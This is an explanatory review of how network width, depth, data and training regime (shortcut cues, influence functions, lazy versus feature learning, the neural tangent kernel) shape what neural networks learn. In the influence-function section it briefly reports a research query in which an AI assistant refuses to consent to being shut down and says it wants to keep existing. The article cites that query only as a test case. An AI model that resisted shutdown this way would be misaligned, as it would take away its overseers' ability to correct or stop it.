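# How Network Width, Depth and Data Change What Neural Networks Prefer to Learn

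## What is an inductive bias, and how could a network's size change it?

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples, called the training set. For almost any training set, many different functions give all the right answers but disagree on other inputs. An inductive bias is whatever makes training end at one of those functions rather than another. Networks have grown enormously over the past decade, and theorists want to know whether growth changes this bias. If it does, a large network and a small one can learn different functions from the same data.

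### Units, layers and training

In the plainest kind of network, the input (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) passes through a stack of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight and adds up the products and a constant. It passes the sum on if the sum is positive, and passes on zero otherwise. With W_k for the grid of weights in layer k and b_k for its constants, layer k computes

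x_k = max(0, W_k x_{k−1} + b_k),

and one further grid of weights turns the last layer's numbers into an answer. Width, written n, is the number of units in each layer. Depth, written L, is the number of layers or, in a transformer (the design behind today's language models), the number of repeated blocks. A plain network with p inputs and s outputs has n²(L − 1) + nL + np + ns weights and constants, by the count that Madhow and Wang (2026) give in *Deep lifts*. So doubling the width of a large network roughly quadruples its weights, while doubling the depth roughly doubles them. A feature is a property of the input that the units in these hidden layers represent and later layers can use: an edge, say, or a patch of red.

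Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a learning system by its architecture, its data, an objective and a learning rule. The objective, or loss, is a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Initialization gives each weight a random starting value. Gradient descent then works out which small change to all the weights would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats:

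θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇Loss(θ_t).

Here θ stands for all the weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. A network interpolates the data when it fits every training example exactly.

### Two cues for one label

A network can be trained to sort handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, with every low digit coloured green and every high digit coloured red. A network that uses only colour will score 100% in training, and so will one that uses only shape, so their training scores can't be used to distinguish them. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) uses a version of this test that swaps the two colours at test time, so that a network using only colour gets every image wrong, while one using only shape still gets every image right. If the test colours were assigned at random instead, the network using only colour would score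 50%.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran a more general form of the experiment on simple drawn objects. In the training images, colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. In the test images the cues no longer agreed, so a network that relied wholly on one cue would score at chance on each of the others, which was one third because there were three possible labels. They trained three different architectures, each from ten random initializations. Every network scored near 100% on colour. The plain network and the vision transformer scored at chance on the other cues, while ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, also learned a little about size and shape. The training data supported all four cues equally, so the preference for colour came from something other than the data.

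### What counts as a bias

That "something other than the data" is close to the original definition of bias. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and Desjardins's survey). This covers two kinds of bias. A network too small to recognise digits by shape cannot learn the shape rule. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls this a restriction bias. A network that could represent either rule but learns the colour rule has a preference bias.

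Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates preference with a polynomial that has many high powers available and a penalty that grows with the power. Given points on a straight line, it returns the straight line, although it could have fitted them with something far wilder. Somebody wrote that penalty down. When gradient descent produces a similar preference with no penalty in the objective, the bias is implicit. (To say that a network "prefers" a function means only that training tends to end there.)

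Making a network larger can change either kind of bias. A larger network may learn a rule based on shape because the smaller network couldn't represent that rule, or because training now arrives at it more often among the rules that both networks can represent. The implicit bias has changed only in the second case. An experiment that reports only one small network failing and one large network succeeding can't distinguish the two cases.

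### Where the preference comes from

Part of a network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, which makes some functions much more common than others among all possible weight settings. Madhow and Wang study a learner that skips gradient descent and picks at random from all the weight settings that fit the training data exactly. They prove that it still generalizes if some much smaller network explains the data. A large network can imitate a small one in an enormous number of ways, so most of the available weight settings compute functions that a small network could also compute. The guarantee loosens as the large network grows, so although it explains why excess size does little harm, it gives no reason to expect size to help.

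Parts of the architecture other than size also affect inductive bias. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained over 6,000 small transformers in which they replaced the standard nonlinear steps, the counterparts of the max(0, ·) above, with curves tuned to one kind of text and defined by 128 numbers. Curves tuned on English prose also improved results on code, while those tuned on mathematics questions did worse than the standard design on both prose and code, so which bias works best depends on the data.

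The path that gradient descent takes is another source of inductive bias. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, in which both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Each gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so training that starts from (1, −1) ends at (2, 0), while training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), the fit with the smallest sum of squares. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount the general result for linear models with at least as many inputs as examples: gradient descent finds the smallest-norm weights that fit the data exactly, even though the loss doesn't reward a small norm.

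The starting point can matter a great deal in real networks. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared four architectures on learning a concept from five example images. From random initial weights, accuracy ranged from 63.5% to 71.7%, depending on the architecture. Optimizing the initial weights beforehand on many similar tasks raised the range to 82.3% to 85.8% and reduced the gap between architectures by more than half, although every architecture still failed on tasks very different from those used to prepare it. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that how strongly image models favoured shape over colour varied widely with the random initialization and over the course of training. In the drawn-object experiment, by contrast, the ranking of cues hardly changed from run to run.

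The training path also favours whatever gradient descent can learn quickly. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that colour alone accounted for about 25% of the variation in the pixels in one set of coloured digits, which makes it a large signal that is easy to learn early in training. Once colour gives the right answers, little error remains to drive the learning of shape. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) attributes this early halt to the usual classification loss.

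Mitchell's definition excludes the data from the bias, but the data determine how much the choice of rule depends on the bias. One red 3 in the training set makes the pure colour rule imperfect, but it may not be enough to make a network use shape instead. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) argues that a network switches only when there are enough such examples to justify a more complicated rule. A later section discusses this account.

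### "Scaling up" changes several things at once

A larger model is usually wider and deeper, and is trained on more data for longer. Suppose the new model classifies by shape where the old one used colour. The extra data may have contained more red 3s, or longer training may have given the model time to learn a slow-to-learn feature. The added width or depth may also have changed the preference itself, even on the same data. The effect of width also depends on the scale of the initial weights and outputs, which helps determine whether hidden features change during training (the feature-learning regime) or barely move (the lazy regime).

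A larger model and more data can have opposite effects on how much inductive bias matters. The forum post *Inductive biases stick around* argues that among models that fit their training data perfectly, larger ones can be simpler, so inductive bias remains important as models grow. A commenter replies that the bias determines less of what a model learns when the data grows and the model stays fixed, but more when the model grows and the data stays fixed.

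An old and small experiment shows why the factors need separating. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, made black-and-white images with two cues, either of which identified the class. One was how the dots were scattered: evenly, towards the centre or towards the corners. The other was a code of three symbols, each a "+" or an "x", placed anywhere in the image. They trained plain networks with one to ten hidden layers and 10 to 500 units per layer, then tested them on images that contained only the symbols. In a second version of the training set, 23% of the images had a misleading scatter of dots. The results for one hidden layer, where guessing scores 33%, were these:

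| Hidden units | Accuracy on symbols, both cues reliable in training | Accuracy on symbols, 23% of dot patterns false in training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.0% | 73.3% |
| 100 | 33.3% | 85.0% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 86.5% |

Wolnitza and Dellen report that when both cues were reliable, neither a fifty-fold increase in width nor a change in depth had an effect. Changing the data did have an effect, and width then also made a difference between 10 and 100 units, but only when the data gave some advantage to using the symbols. These networks are tiny by current standards, so the numbers will not carry over to larger ones. The interaction between width and data might, and a study that varies width on only one dataset could easily miss it.

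### Four meanings of "simple"

Most theories of implicit bias say that networks prefer simple functions. The word has at least four meanings in this literature.

A function is *smooth* if its output changes gradually as its input changes. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures something like this by finding how high a degree a polynomial needs to match the network's output along a straight line between two inputs. A function has *low rank* if it depends on only a few combinations of its inputs. For example, a rank-one function of a thousand-pixel image depends only on a single weighted sum of the pixels. A function *uses few input features* if it depends on only a few of the inputs themselves. A low-rank function may not meet this condition, because its weighted sum can include all thousand pixels. A function has a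 *short description length* if it can be written down in a few bits.

Colour is simpler than shape by all four measures. The average redness of an image is a smooth function of its pixels, it is a single weighted sum of them, a handful of them is enough to judge it, and the rule fits in a line of code. Experiments on the coloured digits can therefore show that a network prefers something simple, but not which kind of simplicity explains the preference.

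In other cases, smoothness and description length disagree, and a commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* gives an example in each direction. A tall square wave that jumps between 1 and −1 at every whole number takes one line to describe but is not smooth at all. A curve that rises slightly for each head and falls slightly for each tail in 10,000 coin tosses is never steep, but describing it takes about 10,000 bits, because no shorter description reproduces the tosses. The commenter also claims that penalizing large weights makes a network smoother without shortening its description. That now looks too strong, because *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) ties the smallest weights that can implement a function to the length of the shortest program for it. However, ordinary training may stop well short of the smallest weights.

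Parameter count cannot replace any of these measures. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this family is flexible enough to have infinite capacity in the standard theory of learning. They also object that description length depends on the language used, so a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. Wilson relies on theorems that bound a network's error on new data by its training error plus a term that grows with its compressed size. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data compress well in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the data. They seem right, so the claim that "larger networks prefer simpler functions" means very little unless its author specifies the measure of simplicity.

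### Abstract features

An abstract feature is a relation, structure or meaning that stays the same when surface details such as colour, wording or word order change. In this sense, shape is more abstract than colour. The way its strokes meet makes a digit a 7, whether it is red or green.

"Abstract" means neither "simple" nor "difficult". *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) observes that a network needs to find only a single pixel of a colour to read it, which is much easier than representing a shape. Wolnitza and Dellen's networks needed about 849 passes through the data to learn the symbols alone, compared with 95 for the dots alone. But their paper defines the higher-level cue as the one that takes longer to learn, so this result is not independent evidence that abstraction slows learning.

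Surface features can be complicated too. Marty and colleagues added to their coloured digits a watermark, a strip of pixels from a bank of random patterns, which a network can exploit only by memorizing the bank. This surface feature needs a long description. An abstract feature can have a short one. "The two halves of this string match" is a relational rule that takes one line to state, while a list of all the matching strings would take pages. A theory on which larger networks prefer shorter descriptions would predict that they shift toward abstract features in the string task but keep relying on colour in the coloured digits, where the surface cue is also the simple one.

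## Do larger models really rely on more abstract features?

Larger models have relied on more abstract features in some experiments and not in others. The best-known results fit a steady move toward abstraction as models grow, but several newer ones do not.

### Training passages that influence an answer

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked for the training passages that made a language model more likely to give a particular answer. The direct method would be to add one passage to the training set, retrain the model and see how the probability of the answer changed. Retraining a large model once per passage costs far too much, so they estimated the change from gradients:

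influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇Loss(z, θ).

Here z is a training passage, f is the log-probability of the answer, and θ is the set of trained weights. The term −∇Loss(z, θ) is the direction in which training on the passage would push the weights, and ∇f(θ) is the direction that would raise the answer's probability fastest. The matrix G adjusts for how strongly each change in the weights affects the model's outputs, and the constant λ keeps the estimated changes small. A score of 1 means one more copy of the passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

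They applied the method to four transformers with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights, and searched millions of 512-token passages. (Tokens are words and word fragments.) In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One of them, about a government coalition, happened to contain the words "continue existing". The top passages for the largest model shared few tokens with the query but had a related theme. In one, a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and in another, a man is close to death in a desert.

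Other queries gave similar contrasts. For an arithmetic problem about a girl selling hair clips, an influential passage for the small model came from a lawsuit over the clips on an elevator cable, while one for the large model worked out an average step by step. The most convincing evidence comes from translation, because it removes the shared wording. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each of two queries and measured their influence on the same queries translated into Korean and Turkish. This influence was negligible for the model with 810 million weights and grew gradually with model size.

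For simple facts, such as which index measures inflation, the influential passages often contained the needed fact at every model size, so the change was not universal. Influence also fell to almost nothing when a passage mentioned the answer before the prompt's subject instead of after it, so even the thematic influence depended on word order, a surface detail. Apart from the translation test, the comparison rests on reading selected passages. For a query about computer code, for example, Grosse and colleagues showed the large model's third-ranked passage because it was an interesting case.

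Influence scores are also only estimates. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Under the Influence* by training pairs of small language models, one on a full set of text and one on the same text without any sentence that showed a chosen grammatical construction or fact. They then checked whether high scores picked out the removed sentences. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact. A passage about survival may therefore rank highly for the shutdown query for some reason other than its theme.

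Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models of 40 million to 760 million weights on ten different training sets. Changes of training set that raised the largest model's loss on a test usually raised the small models' loss too, although the smallest models tracked the largest less closely on two question-answering tests. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) cites this result as a reason to trust findings from small models and the result of Grosse and colleagues as a reason to doubt them.

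The two language-model results are compatible. The largest model that Khaddaj and colleagues trained was smaller than the smallest in the earlier study, and two models' average losses can rise and fall together even if different passages influence each model. Their image results are harder to reconcile with the idea that larger models generally rely on more abstract features. Across image classifiers of very different widths, they found that the training images most helpful for a given test image largely overlapped.

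### Matching objects or matching relations

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) tests whether vision-language models, which take both images and text, prefer to match images by their objects or by the relation between those objects, using a task borrowed from developmental psychology. Each model saw two sample images with a made-up label such as "XXX". Each sample was a row of three shapes in a pattern such as small, large, small. The model then had to pick which of two further images was also an XXX. One repeated the pattern with new objects, while the other reused objects from the samples but broke the pattern. Neither answer is wrong, so the choice measures a preference. Young children tend to start with the object match and move to the relational one as they grow.

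They ran 729 trials on each model, each in both answer orders, and asked for an answer without any written reasoning. The models came from three public families:

| Family | Share of relational matches, from smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 26.3% (E2B), 74.3% (E4B), 99.7% (26B), 100% (31B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 50.0% (0.8B), 47.4% (2B), 77.3% (4B), 89.3% (9B), 85.9% (27B) |
| InternVL3 | 50.1% (1B), 49.5% (2B), 28.9% (8B), 54.1% (14B), 100% (38B) |

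The largest model in each family mostly chose the relation, but preferences changed with size differently across families. A model that always answered "A" would score exactly 50%, so the smallest Qwen3.5 and InternVL3 models may have had no preference between objects and relations. InternVL3's 8B model preferred the surface feature, choosing the object match in 71% of trials. In that family, larger models first used the surface feature more consistently, and only much larger ones switched to the relation. Comparing only the 2B and 8B models would have suggested that larger models rely more on surface features.

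The preference also depended on how strongly the images displayed the relation. InternVL3's 14B model chose the relational match about 10% of the time with two objects per image and 83% with twenty, so its 54% in the table does not mean it was indifferent. Minegishi and colleagues also tested a different relation, in which the samples shared only their number of objects. The share of relational matches again rose with size in all three families, but the preference of Gemma-4's E4B model for the pattern did not carry over to number. It chose the pattern in 74% of trials and the matching number in only 27%.

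Whether the small models failed to identify the relation, or identified it and still answered by the objects, depended on the model family. Gemma-4's smallest model usually followed the objects when it answered directly, but asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its share of relational answers from 26.3% to 83.6%, so it could identify the relation. The smallest Qwen3.5 and InternVL3 models did not improve. Even the Gemma-4 result is not clean evidence of a preference, because writing out the steps gives a model more computation than a direct answer does.

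Minegishi and colleagues then compared how similarly each layer of the models represented the four images. In Qwen3.5's 4B and 9B models, the early layers grouped the images by their objects and the later layers by their relation. The switch happened about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model, but never in the 0.8B model. The larger models therefore still represented the surface features, but the relation outweighed them before the output.

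This experiment measures how a trained model generalises a label from two examples in its prompt. Training shapes this behaviour, so the results are indirect evidence about which functions training favours.

Surface cues and abstract knowledge also coexist in text-only models. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tested models on which of two entities had the larger value of some numerical attribute. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in the position the model tended to choose. Larger models relied more on the numbers they recalled, and the largest were about 1.5 times as likely to be right when those numbers were accurate. But the order of the entities was still the strongest misleading cue at every size, and an entity's fame also still had some effect.

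*Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) tested GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on artificial languages, some made by reversing word order, and reports that larger models depended less on sentence structure and more on meaning. Both count as abstract features, so this is a shift from one kind of abstract feature to another rather than from surface features to abstract ones. In some of these languages, the 14-billion-weight Qwen model predicted text almost as well as in natural language, which suggests that size can also weaken a model's preference for some structures over others.

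### Larger models that generalize less

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Taxonomies* that one kind of abstraction was weaker in larger models. They invented eight creatures and arranged them in a family tree with three levels of branching. Creatures on the same branch shared invented properties, which the training text stated one at a time without ever mentioning a category. Two creatures on the same final branch had six properties in common. The researchers trained existing language models for 5,000 steps on ordinary text mixed with these sentences about the creatures, which made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens.

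The text also gave one creature an extra property, P, and never mentioned it for that creature's closest relative. Suppose it says that "bisder chubbles bragely", and that a ruper is the bisder's closest relative. A model that has picked up the family tree should find it fairly likely that a ruper chubbles bragely too. For comparison, six creatures from other branches each had an extra property of their own, C₁ to C₆. The measure, called the induction advantage, is

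induction advantage = log p(P | ruper) − average of log p(Cᵢ | ruper),

averaged over twelve ways of phrasing the sentence. It is zero if the model expects the relative's property no more than a stranger's. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, the difference disappeared, which confirms that it came from the family tree.

They trained models from two public families, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion weights) and OLMo 2 (1 billion and 7 billion), on identical sentences. The induction advantage fell as the models grew, most clearly between the smallest and the largest. But when they started from later checkpoints of a single model, Pythia 160M or OLMo 2 1B, the advantage generally rose, meaning that models pretrained on more unrelated text made better use of the family tree.

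Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the larger models memorized the facts. A small model can't quickly store every pair of creature and property, so it does better to learn the categories, while a large model can store the pairs and has less need for categories. If this explanation is right, larger models should memorize faster and generalize more slowly early in training, and the Pythia models did both. That doesn't establish the explanation, because nobody changed how well a model could memorize while keeping its size fixed. The researchers acknowledge that larger models might also need more examples before they form categories. In practice, developers give larger models more data, so the weakening might not appear in ordinary training.

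### Spurious correlations that survive scaling

Something similar to the coloured digits example in the previous section happens in post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) studied Tülu 3, an assistant whose developers published its training data. The data included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane, each paired with an answer that corrected the premise. Tülu 3 learned to reject true premises as well, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The effect weakened when the researchers removed some of those examples or added questions with true premises, so the data had caused it.

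Tülu 3 exists in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights that share the same fine-tuning data. To compare them, Murray and colleagues added a surface feature to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the associated behaviour appeared. They tested three pairs:

- a question in Malay or Indonesian, and a very short answer
- the phrase "Write a Python function", and code with no introduction
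- a backstory about a character in a mathematics question, and one particular format of solution

All three sizes had learned the correlations. The 8B model followed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. Three behaviours are too few to rule out a modest benefit from scale, but they do show that a fifty-fold increase in size doesn't make such correlations go away. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a similar result when it tested 15 vision-language models on 124 misleading correlations in images. Even the strongest model often relied on them.

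This persistence is less surprising given how reliable some of the cues were. In another part of Tülu 3's data, 93% of mathematics questions with two numbered parts had answers containing "I hope it is correct". A model that fits its data better should learn such a regularity better. Greater size can lead a model to the intended rule only if something in the data, or a preference formed earlier, favours that rule over the cue.

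### What comparisons within a model family cannot show

Most of these comparisons did not separate width, depth and data. Gemma-4's 31B model has about a fifth more weights than the 26B model, but 60 layers instead of 30. The 26B model also has a different design that uses only about 4 billion of its weights for each token.

The largest language model that Khaddaj and colleagues trained had 19 times as many weights as the smallest but used 370 times as much computation. Since computation is roughly proportional to weights multiplied by training tokens, the larger model must also have been trained on about 19 times as much text. Post-training may differ between sizes too. Minegishi and colleagues tested models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, and the developers may not have tuned every size in the same way.

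Comparing public models by size can even make the effect of size appear reversed. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), a study of whether language models can tell unlikely events from impossible ones, found that the three smallest BLOOM models did better than the 3B and 7B ones, and that Gemma 1 models did better than their Gemma 2 successors. It then used Pythia, whose developers trained every size on the same text in the same order.

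The Pythia models were trained on the same data, but the larger ones are both wider and deeper, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of width and depth. Sobotka and colleagues also kept each model's original learning rate, so size may not be the only reason induction weakened. The Tülu 3 comparison used the same fine-tuning data but different base models. Khaddaj and colleagues' comparison of image classifiers comes closest to testing width alone, and it found the least change. A later section describes grammar experiments that vary only depth. The finding that models' internal representations grow more alike with size, which some researchers attribute to a preference for simplicity, also needs experiments that vary width and depth separately.

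### Findings that a theory should predict

- Between 810 million and 52 billion weights, the most influential training passages for complex queries shift from shared wording to shared themes, while those for simple facts change little.
- Large vision-language models prefer relations to objects, but a mid-sized model can prefer objects more strongly than smaller ones do.
- Larger models continue to represent surface features, and misleading cues continue to affect their answers.
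- With a fixed amount of new data, larger models generalize less along shared categories, whereas more pretraining of the same model makes it generalize more.
- Models with 8 to 405 billion weights all learn a spurious correlation that their fine-tuning data support.
- A change in width alone can have little effect on which training images matter. It also had no effect in the small dot-and-symbol networks of the previous section when both cues were perfectly reliable.

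## When does a very wide network stop learning features?

With one common choice of starting weights, a wider network changes its hidden features less during training, and an infinitely wide one does not change them at all. Theorists can solve the mathematics of this "lazy regime" exactly, so they understand its inductive bias better than that of any other kind of training. The lazy regime also implies that wider networks should be worse at forming new features, which seems to conflict with the finding that larger language models pick up shared themes rather than the shared words that smaller models pick up.

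### Why the weights barely move

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x).

Here wᵢ holds the weights into unit i, aᵢ is the weight from that unit to the output, and φ is the function max(0, ·). Every weight starts as a random number of about size 1. The n terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is about √n in size, and the factor 1/√n scales the starting output to about size 1.

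Suppose training has to raise the output for some input by 1. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that raises the output, so these changes add up where the random starting values cancelled. If every aᵢ moves by an amount δ, the output changes by about

(1/√n) × n × δ = √n δ.

Changing the output by 1 therefore needs a δ of only about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000. By the same reasoning, the incoming weights wᵢ need to change only slightly, so at width 10,000 a unit responds to almost the same random mixture of pixels after training as it did before. The output still changes by 1 because thousands of tiny changes all move it in the same direction.

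### The neural tangent kernel

Since the weights move so little, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Here θ₀ is the set of starting weights, and ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The approximation leaves out the effect of changing several weights together, such as aᵢ and wᵢ. Each joint effect is about 1/n, there are n of them, and their sum is multiplied by 1/√n, so the total error is about 1/√n, which approaches zero as the network widens. The approximate model is linear in its weights but can still be a complicated function of its input.

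Now suppose the network takes one gradient step on a training example x′, where its output is too high by e. The step changes the weights by −ηe∇f(x′; θ₀), which changes the output at any other input x by −ηe K(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It measures how much learning about one input carries over to another. For the network above, it is an average over the hidden units:

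K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ [φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x) φ′(wᵢ·x′) (x·x′)].

The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the incoming weights, so a lazy network still trains all its layers. An average over many random units hardly depends on the particular random values. Jacot and colleagues proved that as a fully connected network of any fixed depth widens, its kernel approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinear step and the spread of the starting weights. They also proved that, for smooth nonlinear steps, the kernel in this limit stays constant throughout training. In their experiments, 200 training steps visibly enlarged the kernel of a network with 500 units per layer but barely changed that of a network with 10,000.

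A constant kernel makes the end of training predictable. If the loss is the squared error and training continues until the network fits every example, the result is

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀).

Here f₀(x) is the network's starting output at x, and y − f₀ lists the differences between the correct outputs and the starting outputs on the training examples. The matrix K holds the kernel's value for every pair of training examples, and k(x) holds its value between x and each training example. Apart from its random starting output, the trained network's prediction is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples. Statisticians call this method kernel regression.

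### How the kernel decides what is easy

A simplified version of the coloured digits shows how a kernel produces a preference. Let colour c and shape s each be +1 or −1, let both always equal the label in training, and suppose that the kernel is K = 9cc′ + ss′. A network that starts with an output of zero then ends at

f = 0.9c + 0.1s.

When a digit's colour indicates +1 and its shape indicates −1, the network outputs 0.8, so it classifies the digit by colour. The kernel already had this 9-to-1 preference for colour over shape before training began.

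In general, a kernel's preferences depend on its eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction ψ satisfies

average over x′ of K(x, x′) ψ(x′) = λ ψ(x),

where the number λ is its eigenvalue. If the network's error has the form of an eigenfunction, training shrinks the error without changing its form. Any other error on the training examples is a sum of eigenfunctions, and each part shrinks separately:

error after time t = Σⱼ cⱼ e^(−λⱼt) ψⱼ(x).

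If colour and shape varied independently in the example above, they would be eigenfunctions with eigenvalues 9 and 1, and the network would learn colour nine times as fast.

Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits and a network with 10,000 units per layer, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenfunction gives almost the same output for every image, so the network first learns the average label. At a learning rate of 1, halving the error takes about 15 steps for the first eigenfunction, 640 for the second and 890 for the third.

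The architecture therefore determines, before training, which functions are easy to learn. A network that stops training early has learned mainly the functions with large eigenvalues. A fully trained network fits every training example, but the kernel still determines its outputs on other inputs, such as the digit whose colour and shape disagreed. Of the four meanings of "simple" in the first section, smoothness is often the closest to this preference for functions with large eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues point out that for another widely used kernel, the functions with small eigenvalues are those that vary rapidly.

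The kernel account also helps explain why a network may favour the less reliable of two cues. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) mixed two cues into inputs of 100 numbers and made one cue a much larger signal. When both cues were 90% reliable, networks relied more on the larger one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less reliable. ResNet-18, an image classifier, also relied on the larger of two coloured objects even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

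Linear models showed little of this bias. When cues sometimes disagree, the data determine how a linear model should weigh them, and enlarging one cue makes no difference. In the colour-and-shape example, the cues never disagreed, so their size mattered. Hermann and colleagues derived the same contrast from the kernels of very wide two-layer networks. Under some simplifying assumptions, the bias appears in networks with the max(0, ·) step but not in linear ones.

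### What a lazy network can do with an abstract rule

A lazy network can combine the features it started with but cannot form new ones. It may still learn an abstract rule, because a wide random network starts with many features and some combination of them may approximate the rule. But it can need a lot of data to find that combination.

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, tested this on a purely relational task. Each input was a pair of symbols, which were random lists of d numbers, and the network had to tell whether the two symbols were the same. The network was trained on a limited set of symbols and tested on new ones, so memorizing the training symbols was not enough.

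Four hidden units can solve most of this task. If S and S′ are the sums of the numbers in the two symbols, the units can compute

f = |S + S′| − ρ|S − S′|,

with a positive output meaning "same". For identical symbols the second term is zero, so the answer is always right. For different symbols the second term usually wins if ρ is large, and with ρ = 10 the answer is right about 94% of the time. The important units are those that give opposite weights to the two symbols, because they respond only to a difference.

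Tong and Pehlevan found that networks in the feature-learning regime developed units of this kind, needed few training symbols, and did equally well whatever the length of the symbols. Lazy networks kept nearly random hidden weights, in which such exact opposites are rare. In the worst case, the number of training symbols they needed grew as d², so doubling the length of each symbol could quadruple the number required. The lazy networks were therefore sensitive to symbol length, which doesn't affect whether two symbols match. Both kinds of network had the same architecture and could represent the same rule, but training changed the lazy networks' features less.

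### Output scale matters, not just width

Width made the network above lazy only because the output was a sum of n terms multiplied by 1/√n. A narrow network can be just as lazy. If its output is multiplied by a large number α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, proved that this works for essentially any smooth model whose output starts at zero. For squared loss, they showed that training is lazy when

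(initial error) × (size of second derivatives) / (size of first derivatives)²

is much less than 1. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both kinds of derivative by α, so the ratio falls in proportion to 1/α, provided the initial error stays about the same.

Simon and colleagues reproduced one of their demonstrations with a network of 200 hidden units that learned to imitate a network with three hidden units. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and turned toward the three directions that the smaller network used. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved, even though the loss fell.

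For two-layer networks, Chizat and colleagues showed that training becomes lazy as n grows if the output multiplier shrinks more slowly than 1/n, as the usual 1/√n does. The section on maximal update parameterization covers the 1/n multiplier, which does not meet this condition. *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (Li, Luo and Zhou, 2024) extended the result to deeper networks. Its measure of output scale grows as √n in the standard NTK setup, but growth as any positive power of n is enough to make training lazy.

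Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied width and output scale together. They trained

F(x) = α[f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)],

where f already includes the factor 1/√n. By the same argument as before, each hidden unit's response has to change by about 1/(α√n), so the product α√n should determine whether training is lazy. They varied α over 11 orders of magnitude at several widths and measured how much the kernel changed during training. When they plotted the change against α√n, the results for different widths fell on the same curve. The crossover came where α was proportional to 1/√n.

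Widening a network from 100 to 10,000 units with α fixed at 1 therefore raises α√n from 10 to 100 and makes training lazier. Also reducing α to 0.1 would keep training as lazy as before. An experiment that widens a network without adjusting the output scale changes both the network's size and its training regime.

The boundary is gradual at any width that anyone can train. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, describes a single scale of richness along which finite networks change smoothly, with a sudden transition only at infinite width. For example, if each unit's response changes by n^(−1/4), where n is the width, the network is lazy in the infinite-width limit, but at width 10,000 the change is still 0.1. A network barely large enough to fit its data always learns features, whatever the value of α, because its weights have to grow very large to fit the last examples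 (Geiger, Petrini and Wyart, 2020, *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*).

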